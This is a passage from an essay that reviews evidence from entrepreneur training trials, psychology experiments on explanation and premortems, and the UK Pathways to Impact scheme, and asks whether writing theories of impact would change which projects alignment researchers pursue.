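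Founders in the control group also wrote down their plans, on canvases that described a business without having to say why it should work. So the trials mostly compare two ways of setting out a plan, and they can't show what would happen to founders who wrote nothing. This may be the more useful comparison for alignment, since most researchers already write descriptions of their projects. The control group had as many sessions as the treated group, with the same instructors, so the treated founders didn't change course simply because somebody was paying attention to them.

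### Endings, redirections and revenue

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They asked whether founders had ended or changed their projects, and counted a redirection as radical if it involved a major change to what the firm offered or whom it served.

Over this period 34% of all firms ended their project. The training made firms 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so (p = .001). If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in about one in a thousand such studies. The training also brought endings forward by about 2.7 weeks on average.

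| Trial | Firms | Effect on the share ending their project | Effect on the number of radical redirections per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = .647) | +0.26 (p = .021) |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = .044) | +0.01 (p = .860) |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = .084) | −0.47 (p = .194) |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = .035) | −0.04 (p = .588) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = .001) | −0.05 (p = .486) |

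The effect on endings is fairly consistent. The first trial found only a small effect, but it had too few firms to measure it well.

In the first trial, treated firms made more radical redirections than control firms, but the later trials found no such increase, and the pooled effect is close to zero. Camuffo and colleagues now think the training makes redirection more focused rather than more frequent. Across all four trials, treated firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical redirection (p = .003) and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two (p = .001). Few firms in the first trial redirected more than once, so that trial could hardly have shown the second effect. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but they seem to have reached it after a simpler pattern failed to hold, so it deserves less confidence than the result on endings.

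Treated firms also earned about 7,000 euros more on average than control firms (p = .030). This average depends heavily on a few firms. Many had no revenue, while one increased its revenue by almost 1.5 million euros. The London trial produced the largest estimated gain, about 12,200 euros, but the estimate was very imprecise. *Unleashing the value of a “scientific approach” to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026), a review by proponents of the method, reports that another analysis of the London trial found no average gain when it used the logarithm of revenue, which gives less weight to the biggest earners.

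The training changed founders' habits less than one might expect, given its effect on whether they stopped. The assistants used the phone interviews to score how far each founder relied on theories and tests to make decisions, from 0 to 5. Treated founders scored only 0.32 points higher than control founders. Perhaps the scale is crude, or perhaps a small change in habits is enough to make people stop if they were already close to stopping. The training might also have encouraged founders to stop through something the scale doesn't measure, such as making it more respectable to admit that an idea was wrong.

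### Better search and greater doubt

Camuffo and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, "efficient search", a theory helps founders look for better ideas in the right places. In the second, "methodic doubt", stating a theory reminds founders of all the ways it could be wrong, so they demand more before committing to an idea.

In the model, a founder judges one idea at a time and commits to it if its chance of success is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder considers the next idea, switches to it if it looks likely to clear the threshold, and ends the project if it doesn't.

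An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the threshold is 30%, the founder's current idea has just fallen below it, and three other ideas have chances of 50%, 25% and 20%. A founder who can't tell the three apart would give each the average, about 32%, and might redirect three times to try them all. A founder with a good theory would redirect at most once, to the best idea, and stop if it fell short, because the other two are below the threshold.

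Doubt affects the threshold. If spelling out the theory makes the founder demand a chance of more than 50%, none of the three ideas is good enough, and the founder ends the project instead of redirecting it.

Better search alone should lead more founders to commit to an idea and fewer to end their projects. More founders ended their projects, so Camuffo and colleagues conclude that doubt affected that decision more than search did. If fewer had, they could have concluded the opposite. Two opposing mechanisms can fit almost any result, and the trials didn't measure anyone's threshold. The account is plausible, but it would take more direct tests to establish it, as Camuffo and colleagues accept.

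### Whether founders dropped the right projects

Coali and colleagues provide some evidence on doubt. They studied the 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial, so their study isn't an independent replication, but it adds data on the founders' expectations and a follow-up after about five years.

During the trials, founders regularly rated their project's expected value from 0 to 100 and estimated how likely they were to end it. Treated founders had lowered their expectations by eight weeks into the training, while control founders' expectations stayed roughly level at first and fell later. Among founders who eventually quit, the treated ones soon raised their estimates of how likely they were to quit, while the control ones initially lowered theirs. Advocates of written theories would predict this order, with doubt coming before the decision.

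Doubt could also make people abandon good projects. To check, Coali and colleagues asked two consultants at an Italian start-up incubator to rate 330 of the founders' pitches, all written before the training. The consultants did not know which training each founder had received or which projects had survived. Projects dropped by treated founders had scored no higher than projects dropped by control founders. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores may not be a very good measure of quality. Projects that later raised outside money had averaged 40 out of 100, against 37 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

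Among projects that founders kept going, 20% in the treated group raised outside funding during the trials, compared with 10% in the control group. The treated founders may have kept better projects or improved them more, and comparing only the surviving projects can't distinguish between these explanations.

By the end of the original trials, 45.3% of treated founders had ended their projects, compared with 31.8% of control founders. About five years after the training began, the figures were 75.8% and 81.8%, a difference that isn't statistically clear. The training seems mostly to have led founders to drop projects earlier, and many of them would have dropped those projects eventually without it.

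Ending a project earlier is still a changed choice, and the time saved may be valuable. Treated founders reported starting an average of 0.81 new projects after the trials, against 0.48 in the control group, which suggests that they used some of that time to start new projects. But these averages come from interviews with 81% of the treated founders and only 67% of the control founders. If the control founders who had started new projects were too busy to answer, the real difference would be smaller.

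The follow-up interviewers also asked founders why they had stopped. 29% of treated founders said they had failed to validate or develop the idea, compared with 19% of control founders. This fits the theory that treated founders had tested their ideas more seriously. However, founders were recalling decisions from years earlier, and the course may have taught the treated founders to describe failure in these terms.

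### Trials published in 2025 and 2026

The four pooled trials can't show whether the theory or the testing caused the effects. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, came closer to separating the two. They randomly assigned 151 founders of agricultural businesses in Tanzania to two kinds of training. Both groups learned to turn their assumptions into hypotheses and test them quickly with customers, but one group first had to develop a theory of how the parts of the business would work together to create value.

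The two groups ended their projects at similar rates. The group with a theory did better financially, and made more changes that affected both the core of the business and its daily operations, perhaps because its members understood how the parts fitted together.

The result on endings suggests that founders may drop projects because they test specific predictions, and that writing out the whole chain of reasoning may add little. But with about 75 founders in each group, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise in endings like that in the pooled trials. Even the group without a theory had to state its hypotheses, so the trial can't show whether founders would have run the right tests without stating any.

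Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Performance*, made the same comparison with a much larger sample of 1,556 early-stage startups in eight countries, and added a third group as a control. They estimate that founders who learned to use theories and evidence had 1.7 times higher cumulative sales growth than either of the other groups. Learning to experiment without a theory brought no significant short-term benefit. This makes a stronger case for theory, but sales growth is a poor measure of whether founders chose different projects, because a founder could sell more by running the same business better.

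Learning a structured method doesn't always make founders quit. In their 2026 review, Camuffo and colleagues describe an online trial in which Gambardella and Messinese taught 308 Italian founders one of three courses. Compared with general training, learning to theorise and test raised the share who quit by 6.4 percentage points. Another course taught founders to act first and build the venture around what others will commit to. It seems to have lowered the share by 5.3 points, though this estimate was less certain. So the content of a course seems to matter, beyond any effect of spending hours thinking about one's business.

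However, training can make founders more likely to quit even without any special emphasis on theories. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026), by a separate American team, reports on 553 science and technology startups in co-working spaces, some of which received short, intensive training in entrepreneurship. The trained startups were more likely to shut down, and did so sooner, while the survivors raised more money. This resembles the Italian results, except that trained founders were less likely to start another company after a shutdown. Whether the time saved goes into new projects may depend on what else the founders could be doing.

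The American trial is also valuable because most of the others come from one network of researchers. The 2026 review acknowledges this and, although its authors helped develop the method, warns against recommending it more widely than the evidence supports.

### What carries over to alignment research

The trials are the best evidence that learning to state and test a theory can change what people work on. Applying their results to alignment research assumes that researchers resemble founders in the ways that matter, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

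The founders' training combined stating a theory with testing it and getting expert comments, whereas a researcher who fills in a template alone only states the theory. The 2026 review describes some evidence from the London trial that these parts depend on each other. Among firms that made at least one radical redirection, high scores for theorising or for experimenting were each associated with a lower chance of stopping after one, but the combination was associated with a higher chance. These are correlations within a single trial, so they are only suggestive.

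The instructors also knew which group they were teaching. Camuffo and colleagues supervised the sessions to keep standards equal, and in the second Milan trial and the Turin trial the researchers avoided telling all the instructors except one what they hoped to find. Removing that instructor's groups did not change the results. Still, an instructor who has just spent an hour teaching people to doubt their ideas might well encourage the next group more without meaning to.

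The biggest difference between founders and alignment researchers is how soon they can test their assumptions. The founder with the memory cards could see within months which advertisements worked. An alignment researcher may be relying on an assumption that no survey can settle, such as how models much more capable than today's will behave, or what a company will do under pressure several years from now.

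Some steps in a theory of impact, such as the transfer step in the lie-detector example, are easier to test than others. The trials are most relevant to steps like that one, and to the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses. They are much weaker evidence on whether writing down the other steps would help.

Researchers who copied the founders too closely might drop the wrong projects. The 2026 review says it is unclear whether trained founders are giving up bad ideas or "projects for which data was simply harder to obtain". This may not matter much for founders, since an idea that nobody can test cheaply is often a poor business. But some of the most important problems in alignment may be ones that nobody can yet test. Coali and colleagues accept that gathering evidence may not be feasible for very novel ideas, and that theorising may be too difficult or expensive when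 uncertainty is extreme.

Stopping a project also means something different for founders than for alignment researchers. The average founding team in Coali and colleagues' sample spent about 11 hours a week on its project, and most projects had no prototype, so many founders could stop without giving up their main source of income. An alignment researcher who drops a project usually starts another in the same field, perhaps with the same mentor and funding. In the trials' terms, that is closer to a radical redirection than to an ending, and the evidence on redirections is weaker.

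Finally, the method may not suit beginners. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* (Novelli and Spina, 2021) found that the London training helped firms with well-developed businesses, because they used it to adjust their existing strategy. Less developed firms went back to basic questions, and had more uncertainty and worse short-term results than similar firms in the control group. Something similar could happen to a newcomer who begins to question a project halfway through a ten-week research programme like MATS. This might help the newcomer's later work, but the paper would be unfinished when the programme ended.

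### How many researchers a trial would need

Someone could avoid most of these problems by running a trial with alignment researchers. The difficulty is finding enough of them.

Suppose that writing a theory of impact has the same effect on researchers as the training had on founders, raising the share who drop their project from about 29% to 39%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and use a 5% threshold for statistical significance. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number of projects needed in each is:

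n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that drop their project in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With the unrounded shares of 29.1% and 38.9%, n = 7.84 × 0.444 ÷ 0.0096, or roughly 360 projects in each group. The four founder trials combined were only just large enough to meet this requirement.

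A training cohort in alignment might have about 60 people. At two cohorts a year, a trial would take six years to reach 720 participants, and the field would probably have changed a great deal by then. A trial with a single cohort, split into two groups of 30, would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the effect. It would have an 80% chance only if the effect were large enough to raise the share of dropped projects from 29% to about 63%. Failing to find a significant difference in one cohort would therefore be very weak evidence that there is no effect.

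Even 720 participants may be too few. Researchers who share a mentor often work on related projects and may change course together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent people. Participants in different groups would also talk to each other. The founder trials reduced this problem by teaching the groups at different times and putting people who already knew each other in the same group, which would be difficult with researchers who share an office. To separate the effect of writing from the effects of teaching and feedback, the organisers would need a third group of 360.

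A trial could be smaller if it measured doubt instead of dropped projects, because ratings contain more information than a yes-or-no outcome. As in the Italian trials, participants could regularly rate from 0 to 100 how valuable they expect their project to be and how likely they are to abandon it. If writing lowered the average value rating by half a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, the trial would need about 63 people in each group, or roughly two cohorts. This would test whether writing makes researchers doubt their projects. Testing whether they then act on that doubt would still require following more people for longer.

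## Psychological experiments on whether writing loosens or hardens a commitment

Psychological experiments suggest that writing out the case for a project could make researchers either less or more attached to it. People who try to explain how something works often find that they can't, which should make them more willing to change their plans. But people who explain why something is true, or why they favour it, tend to become more confident in it. Someone writing a theory of impact usually does both, by laying out the steps through which the research should help and arguing that it is worth doing.

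None of these experiments involved alignment researchers, and many used members of the public who took part online for a small payment. The experiments mostly bear on whether people who expose an assumption come to doubt it, which is only the middle part of the argument for writing. Few experimenters measured whether anyone then acted differently.

### Explaining how something works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items, with an effect size of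 d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, in two of the studies. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. A theory of impact is also supposed to describe a causal chain, so its author may make the same mistake. Expertise may not help much. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics.

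One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" probably wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A researcher could make a similar mistake with a lie detector for AI models, because it is much easier to say what the detector is for than how its existence would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model.

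People who notice their ignorance may still miss the gap that matters. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with a total of 831 people. Participants rated their understanding of six things, and those in the explanation groups then explained one of the six and rated all of them again. People who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for helicopters and sewing machines.

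In the second and third experiments, a control group typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and its members also lowered their ratings. In the second experiment, the average rating of the explained device fell from 3.47 to 3.11, while the control group's fell from 3.56 to 3.37, so about half of the fall happened without any explaining. In the third experiment, the average fell by 0.21 points with explaining and 0.15 without.

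If these results carry over, writing a theory of impact might make researchers feel less knowledgeable in general without drawing their attention to the assumption the theory depends on. This could still be useful if someone knowledgeable then reads the document. In earlier work, Meyers's group found that people who had just failed to explain an economic issue changed their opinions more after hearing the consensus among economists than after hearing the same consensus among the public. Participants who had not tried to explain anything didn't show this difference. Perhaps writing works partly by making researchers more willing to listen to an expert. But *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023) reached the less encouraging conclusion stated in its title.

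### Whether doubt changes people's views

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether people who discover how little they understand also change their minds. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and had each person explain how two of them work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 who gave their opinion both before and after explaining, the average distance from a neutral position fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a maximum of 3.

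A second experiment compared explaining a policy with listing reasons for one's position on it. The 47 people who explained became more moderate, while the 65 who listed reasons did not change on average. The difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant (p ≈ .05).

In a third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or give to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who listed reasons. This result is closer to a changed choice than a changed rating is, but deciding not to donate 20 cents is not much like dropping a research agenda.

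Crawford and Ruscio (2021) could not reproduce the effect on opinions. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, they repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third with 343. As in the original experiments, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one passed a further test for judging replications.

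Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after a period of political conflict, and asked about more controversial policies than the original study did. People who had put their understanding of a policy into words took more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result.

The replications deserve more weight because they were much larger than the original experiments. Together, the studies suggest that people fairly reliably feel they understand a mechanism less after explaining it, but often keep the same opinions. A researcher could likewise admit to having no idea how one step in a theory of impact would happen and remain just as keen on the project. People may hold political views more stubbornly than views about research, but researchers who have built their careers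 on a method also have reasons to be stubborn.

### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

Prompting people to consider the opposite possibility seems to reduce bias more than telling them to be fair. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 participants on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their first impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They prompted others to consider the opposite, either through instructions or through materials that made that possibility more obvious. Considering the opposite corrected the biases more. This suggests that a template asking for an "honest assessment" of a project would reduce bias less than one asking what the author would conclude if the key experiment came out the other way.

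Working backwards from the goal may also help people see obstacles. In four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned backwards from the end point predicted that the task would take longer than people who planned forwards or received no instructions about direction. In the one experiment that measured bias, their predictions were also less biased. They seemed to pay more attention to interruptions and competing demands, and sometimes had new ideas about the plan. But they were predicting when they would finish a task, so the experiments don't show that planning backwards helps people decide whether to do it.

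The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, is a more dramatic way to bring out problems. *The premortem*, by Collins, describes how a leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Team members separately write down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention, and then take turns reading them out. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent team member revealed that the project's algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops that soldiers used in the field. The developers then adopted a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. The exercise seems to have changed the team's method, though the story comes from Klein, who promotes the technique.

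Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for it by 30%. In the 1989 experiment Klein cited, people produced about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

There is better evidence that premortems lower confidence. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan to change email passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did a filler task (d = 0.81). In a second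 experiment with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The 2010 study also found that confidence recovered most in the premortem group once the students had listed solutions. This matters for research plans like those at MATS, where scholars could gain marks both for describing possible failures and for planning how to deal with them. Planning the solutions might undo most of the doubt created by describing the failures. This is fine if the solutions are good, but people can nearly always think of some mitigation to write down, whether or not it would work.

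Lower confidence isn't always an improvement, either. If a project is promising and its team is already cautious, a premortem could make the team too pessimistic. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which students became less overconfident after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, but found no such effect.

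The evidence on whether premortems change what people do is mixed. Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams, and gave each 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts judged that teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

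*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less success with premortems across four studies of 2,345 people. Most were predicting the results of basketball playoffs or their own fantasy football teams, or setting themselves health goals. Imagining failure made people less confident, but also more inclined to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than other participants to try to improve their results, for example by doing more research or revising a prediction.

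The torpedo teams had to recommend changes to a plan somebody else had made, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' participants were thinking about their own predictions and goals. This may explain why only the torpedo teams came up with useful changes. If so, a premortem might work better when a colleague does it for the researcher. A researcher working alone might write that the project failed because companies weren't interested or AI progressed too fast, and overlook the experiment they could have run in the first week.

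### How explaining a choice can harden it

Koehler's 1991 review covers experiments in which people explained why a claim might be true and then believed it more. This can happen even when the experimenter picked the claim. Koehler suggested that people temporarily treat the claim as true while they explain it, and then keep seeing the evidence from that point of view.

This could also be why premortems lower confidence. People find a project's future success or failure more believable after they explain it. If the same tendency produces both results, neither explaining success nor explaining failure necessarily brings people closer to the truth. A premortem might still usefully correct people who start out too optimistic, as founders of projects often do.

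The failed replications of the policy experiments also support the hardening prediction. Although explaining how a policy works didn't make people more moderate, Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce the older finding that people who justify their beliefs come to hold them more strongly. In the original experiments, Fernbach and colleagues found no such effect overall, but people's views did become more extreme when they gave an evaluation of the policy as their reason. "This work is extremely important" would be such a reason.

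People also judge arguments against their beliefs more harshly than arguments for them. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which participants spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, put more effort into refuting them, and judged them to be weaker. Greenwald (1986) lists many related findings and concludes that people clearly favor their preliminary hypotheses when judging them. Researchers who write an "objections and replies" section in a research plan are therefore likely to work hard at refuting the objections and to produce some good replies.

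People can also become more committed to a course of action because they chose it themselves, even if they write nothing down. Staw (1976) found that people put more money into a failing course of action if they had chosen it themselves. This suggests that a theory of impact will be a worse test of a project if its author has already spent a year on it.

The most useful hardening effect seems to come from if-then plans, in which people decide in advance when, where and how they will act, such as "if it is nine o'clock on Monday, then I will start the report". In Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, such plans made people considerably more likely to do what they intended (d = 0.65). A project timeline works in a similar way, and could keep a team going when it ought to stop. But a team can also make an if-then plan to quit, such as "if the detector does no better than chance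 on models trained to lie, then we will drop it". This is one of Dewar's signposts with the response already decided.

### Preregistration

Many scientists already write down a commitment of this sort when they preregister a study, which means filing a dated description of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they see the data. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that preregistration is well suited to showing scientists how little they understand. This is plausible, since it is hard to say which result would count against a vague theory, but Heck offers no data to support it.

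Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers about how preregistration had affected their work, or how they expected it to. Most respondents thought it improved the quality of their projects, though many complained that it added stress and made projects take longer. If a researcher changes the design of an experiment because a question on the preregistration form was hard to answer, the writing has redirected the project, at least slightly. But this evidence is self-reported, mostly by people who had chosen to preregister, so it may be biased in favor of preregistration.

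Researchers don't always follow their preregistered plans. Meyers and colleagues preregistered all three of their experiments on explanation and planned to use a fairly complex statistical model, but they reported a simpler analysis for each experiment after a suggestion from the journal's editor. They disclosed the change, put the planned analysis in the supplementary material, and reported that the two analyses agreed. Preregistration let readers see what had changed. One article can't show how often researchers depart from their plans, or how often they admit it.

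Preregistration is a better model for how alignment researchers might test an assumption than for how they might choose a project. By the time scientists preregister a study, they have normally decided what to study and often secured funding. Filling in the form might expose a weak measurement and lead them to a better way of measuring the same thing, but it would rarely lead them to ask whether anyone needs the result.

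### Which prompts should loosen a commitment

The clearest difference is between asking people how something works, which lowers their confidence that they understand it, and asking them why it is right, which can strengthen the belief they started with. Asking people to imagine failure also lowers their confidence. In all these cases, the evidence for changes in confidence is much better than the evidence for changes in behavior.

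It probably matters whether people write before or after they commit. Staw's result suggests that writing beforehand is better, but the experiments on explanation did not compare people who wrote the same document at different times. The founder trials can't settle this either, because many founders had already started their businesses when the training began.

The evidence about private and public writing is weakest. People may defend a plan more firmly once others have seen it, but an audience can also hold them to a promise to stop. Practitioners in government have avoided the question by not writing at all. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe running premortems on government strategies "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". They worried that the press or Congress might learn of the exercise, which could distort the debate and weaken support for the strategy, and that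 participants might use it to water down or delay a plan. If alignment organisations have similar worries, their frankest discussions will not be written down.

Two invented prompts show how much the wording could matter. Suppose that halfway through a project, a funder sends this one to the team building a lie detector:

> Explain why your project is important for reducing risks from advanced AI. Describe the main risks to the project and how you will manage them.

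The team could truthfully answer that deceptive models would be dangerous, that a detector would be cheap to run, and that the main risk is poor performance on new models, which it will manage by testing more of them. In this answer, the team justifies a choice it has already made to people who could fund it, and ends with solutions. I expect the team would finish writing at least as confident as before. It would also not have addressed where to get trustworthy examples of models that lie without being told to.

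The second prompt is for private use, before the team has chosen between two projects:

> For each project, what would you write as the steps from a finished result to somebody acting differently? Who acts at each step, and why would they? If two years passed and the project changed nothing, what is the most likely reason that you could have discovered in the first month? How would you complete the sentence "If we see … by …, we will stop"?

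Here the team has to say where its examples will come from, because a company can't use the laboratory detector in a release decision without them. Asking for a reason the team could have discovered makes it harder to blame bad luck. The final sentence is an if-then plan, such as stopping if the detector's balanced accuracy on models trained to lie is below 0.65 by the end of March.

Asking about two projects also guards against the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found, because an equal drop in both ratings doesn't change which project the team prefers. Suppose the team rates the lie detector at 70 out of 100 and its alternative at 60. If writing makes the team less sure of everything and lowers both ratings by 10 points, the detector still leads by 60 to 50. But if the team also discovers that it has no source of examples and lowers the detector's rating by another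 15 points, the alternative leads by 50 to 45.

Even the second prompt would probably change few projects on its own, because people in these experiments often felt less sure but carried on anyway. It could also do harm. Richard Ngo's objection about unforeseeable discoveries applies to the question about who acts and why, and a team that invents a stopping rule in an afternoon may pick a bad threshold and then follow it too strictly.

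Either prompt would be much less useful if the team asked a chatbot to answer it, because people seem to discover the gaps in their understanding by trying to explain something themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they can mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. A researcher who reads a fluent theory of impact written by a model might become more confident in the project without having tested any step of the theory.

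## Whether impact statements are written mainly for show

Many people suspect that researchers write about their impact to please somebody, then do the work they had already planned. The alignment field is too small and young to test this well. But funders and conferences elsewhere in science have made thousands of researchers write such statements, and some have since studied the statements they received.

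### What "performative" means

A document is performative if it satisfies a reader but doesn't affect the choice it describes. A private note that changes nothing is ineffective but not performative, because it has no reader to satisfy.

An impact statement can be performative and still sincere, though people often use "performative" to mean "insincere". Suppose a researcher believes that a lie detector will make AI companies safer, writes this in a grant application, gets the money and builds the detector exactly as planned. The application is sincere, but it is performative because writing it didn't change the work. Suppose another applicant promises to work with an AI company only because the funder likes partnerships. That promise is insincere, but it may change the project a great deal if the company's staff bring their own models and problems.

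An impact statement written before its author chose a project can still be mainly for show if the author never seriously considered any other project, so timing doesn't settle the question either.

Documents written mainly for show can still be useful. In a 2012 review of guidance on theories of change in international development, Danielle Stein and Craig Valters identified four main purposes for them: strategic planning, description, monitoring and evaluation, and learning. A charity that describes its programme clearly to a donor has achieved one of these purposes even if it never reconsiders the programme. Because the review covered guidance documents, it does not show how often charities changed a programme after writing a theory of change.

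An impact statement can also affect what researchers work on without changing their minds. If a funder rejects an application because the impact section is weak, the applicant may have to drop the project, even if they learned nothing from writing the section.

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic doesn't have to accuse anyone of lying. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Authors choose their project before they write the statement.
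2. The reader controls money or approval that the authors want.
3. Authors who admit doubts are less likely to get it.
4. Nobody checks later whether the authors did what they wrote.

If all four hold, an author has already put work into a project, has a reason to make it sound good, and can promise almost anything without penalty. Most people in that position would write a persuasive justification and continue the project.

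The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of this pattern in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures that society regards as proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources. Following the structures closely would often interfere with the work, so organisations keep the two separate and avoid inspecting the work too carefully. On this view, a university can sincerely value impact, employ people to help with impact statements, and still let its physicists choose experiments as they always have.

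The premises make it likely, but not certain, that the document is written for show. An author might notice a gap while writing, however strong the incentive to hide it. The premise about the reader's power can also support the opposite conclusion, since a reader who controls the money is well placed to insist on changes.

### Pathways to Impact in the UK

The UK's research councils introduced a requirement called Pathways to Impact in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, grant applicants attached two pages on how they would work with people outside academia and bring about change there. They also wrote a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how.

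Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, reported interviews with 50 senior academics at two research-intensive universities in the UK and Australia, where funders had a similar requirement. Some had reviewed impact statements as well as written them. Several called the statements "charades" or "made up stories". The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, which describes the same interviews, quotes a UK professor on overclaiming: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

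The interviews support the premises about money and doubt, at least as academics perceive them. Interviewees commonly thought that people whose work had no obvious use, such as theoretical physicists and literary theorists, more or less had to inflate their claims. An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to do so would get into trouble with their head of department. But interviews with 50 people at two elite universities can't show how common such exaggeration is, so they don't justify the Times Higher Education headline *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’* (2016).

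The interviews, too, are mostly about whether the statements are sincere. A professor who exaggerates a project's benefits might have chosen that project anyway, or might have chosen it because its benefits were easier to exaggerate. To find out which, someone would have to ask what the professor would have proposed without the requirement.

Some researchers report that demands for impact changed what they studied. Fast Track Impact (2018), a firm that trains academics to achieve impact, quotes an archaeologist who found that choosing questions by real-world need can lead to tedious, unpublishable work. A psychologist reported "doing shit research because I thought that's what they wanted". These researchers were probably reacting to general pressure to be useful rather than to a two-page form. Still, their accounts suggest that academics don't always ignore such demands, and that the resulting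 changes don't always improve their research.

There is fairly good evidence that few people checked the plans. *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) summarises a review that Holliman led for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of the research councils. Researchers were confused about whether they needed a high-quality plan to get funded. Panels assessed the plans inconsistently and gave priority to what they saw as the real research, so applicants did not ask for money to carry the plans out. The review found little evidence that anyone actively managed progress against the plans after the award.

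UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the councils, dropped both documents from 1 March 2020. In an internal memo, quoted in the introduction to Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020), *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements*, UKRI credited the requirement with helping to change research culture, but said that in most cases the information did not "enable us to make better funding decisions". So the statements often influenced neither the funder's choice nor the applicant's. The memo isn't neutral evidence, since UKRI was justifying a cut that was part of a wider government review of paperwork, as Research Professional News reported, but it is still a striking admission about a form the funder had required for a decade.

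The requirement had some practical effects. In the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*, a member of staff who supports public engagement admits that researchers often left the statement until last. But it also prompted them to look for help, and about 15% of researchers in Oxford's mathematical, physical and life sciences departments were using it to request money for public engagement. A physics project might add a series of school visits, for example, which changes the project but not the physics research.

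After UKRI ended the requirement in March 2020, it still expected applicants to cover impact in their main case for funding, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. Two years later, UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in proposals again. Comparing the projects people proposed before and after March 2020 would therefore only test a separate attachment against an integrated section, because both groups would have written something about impact.

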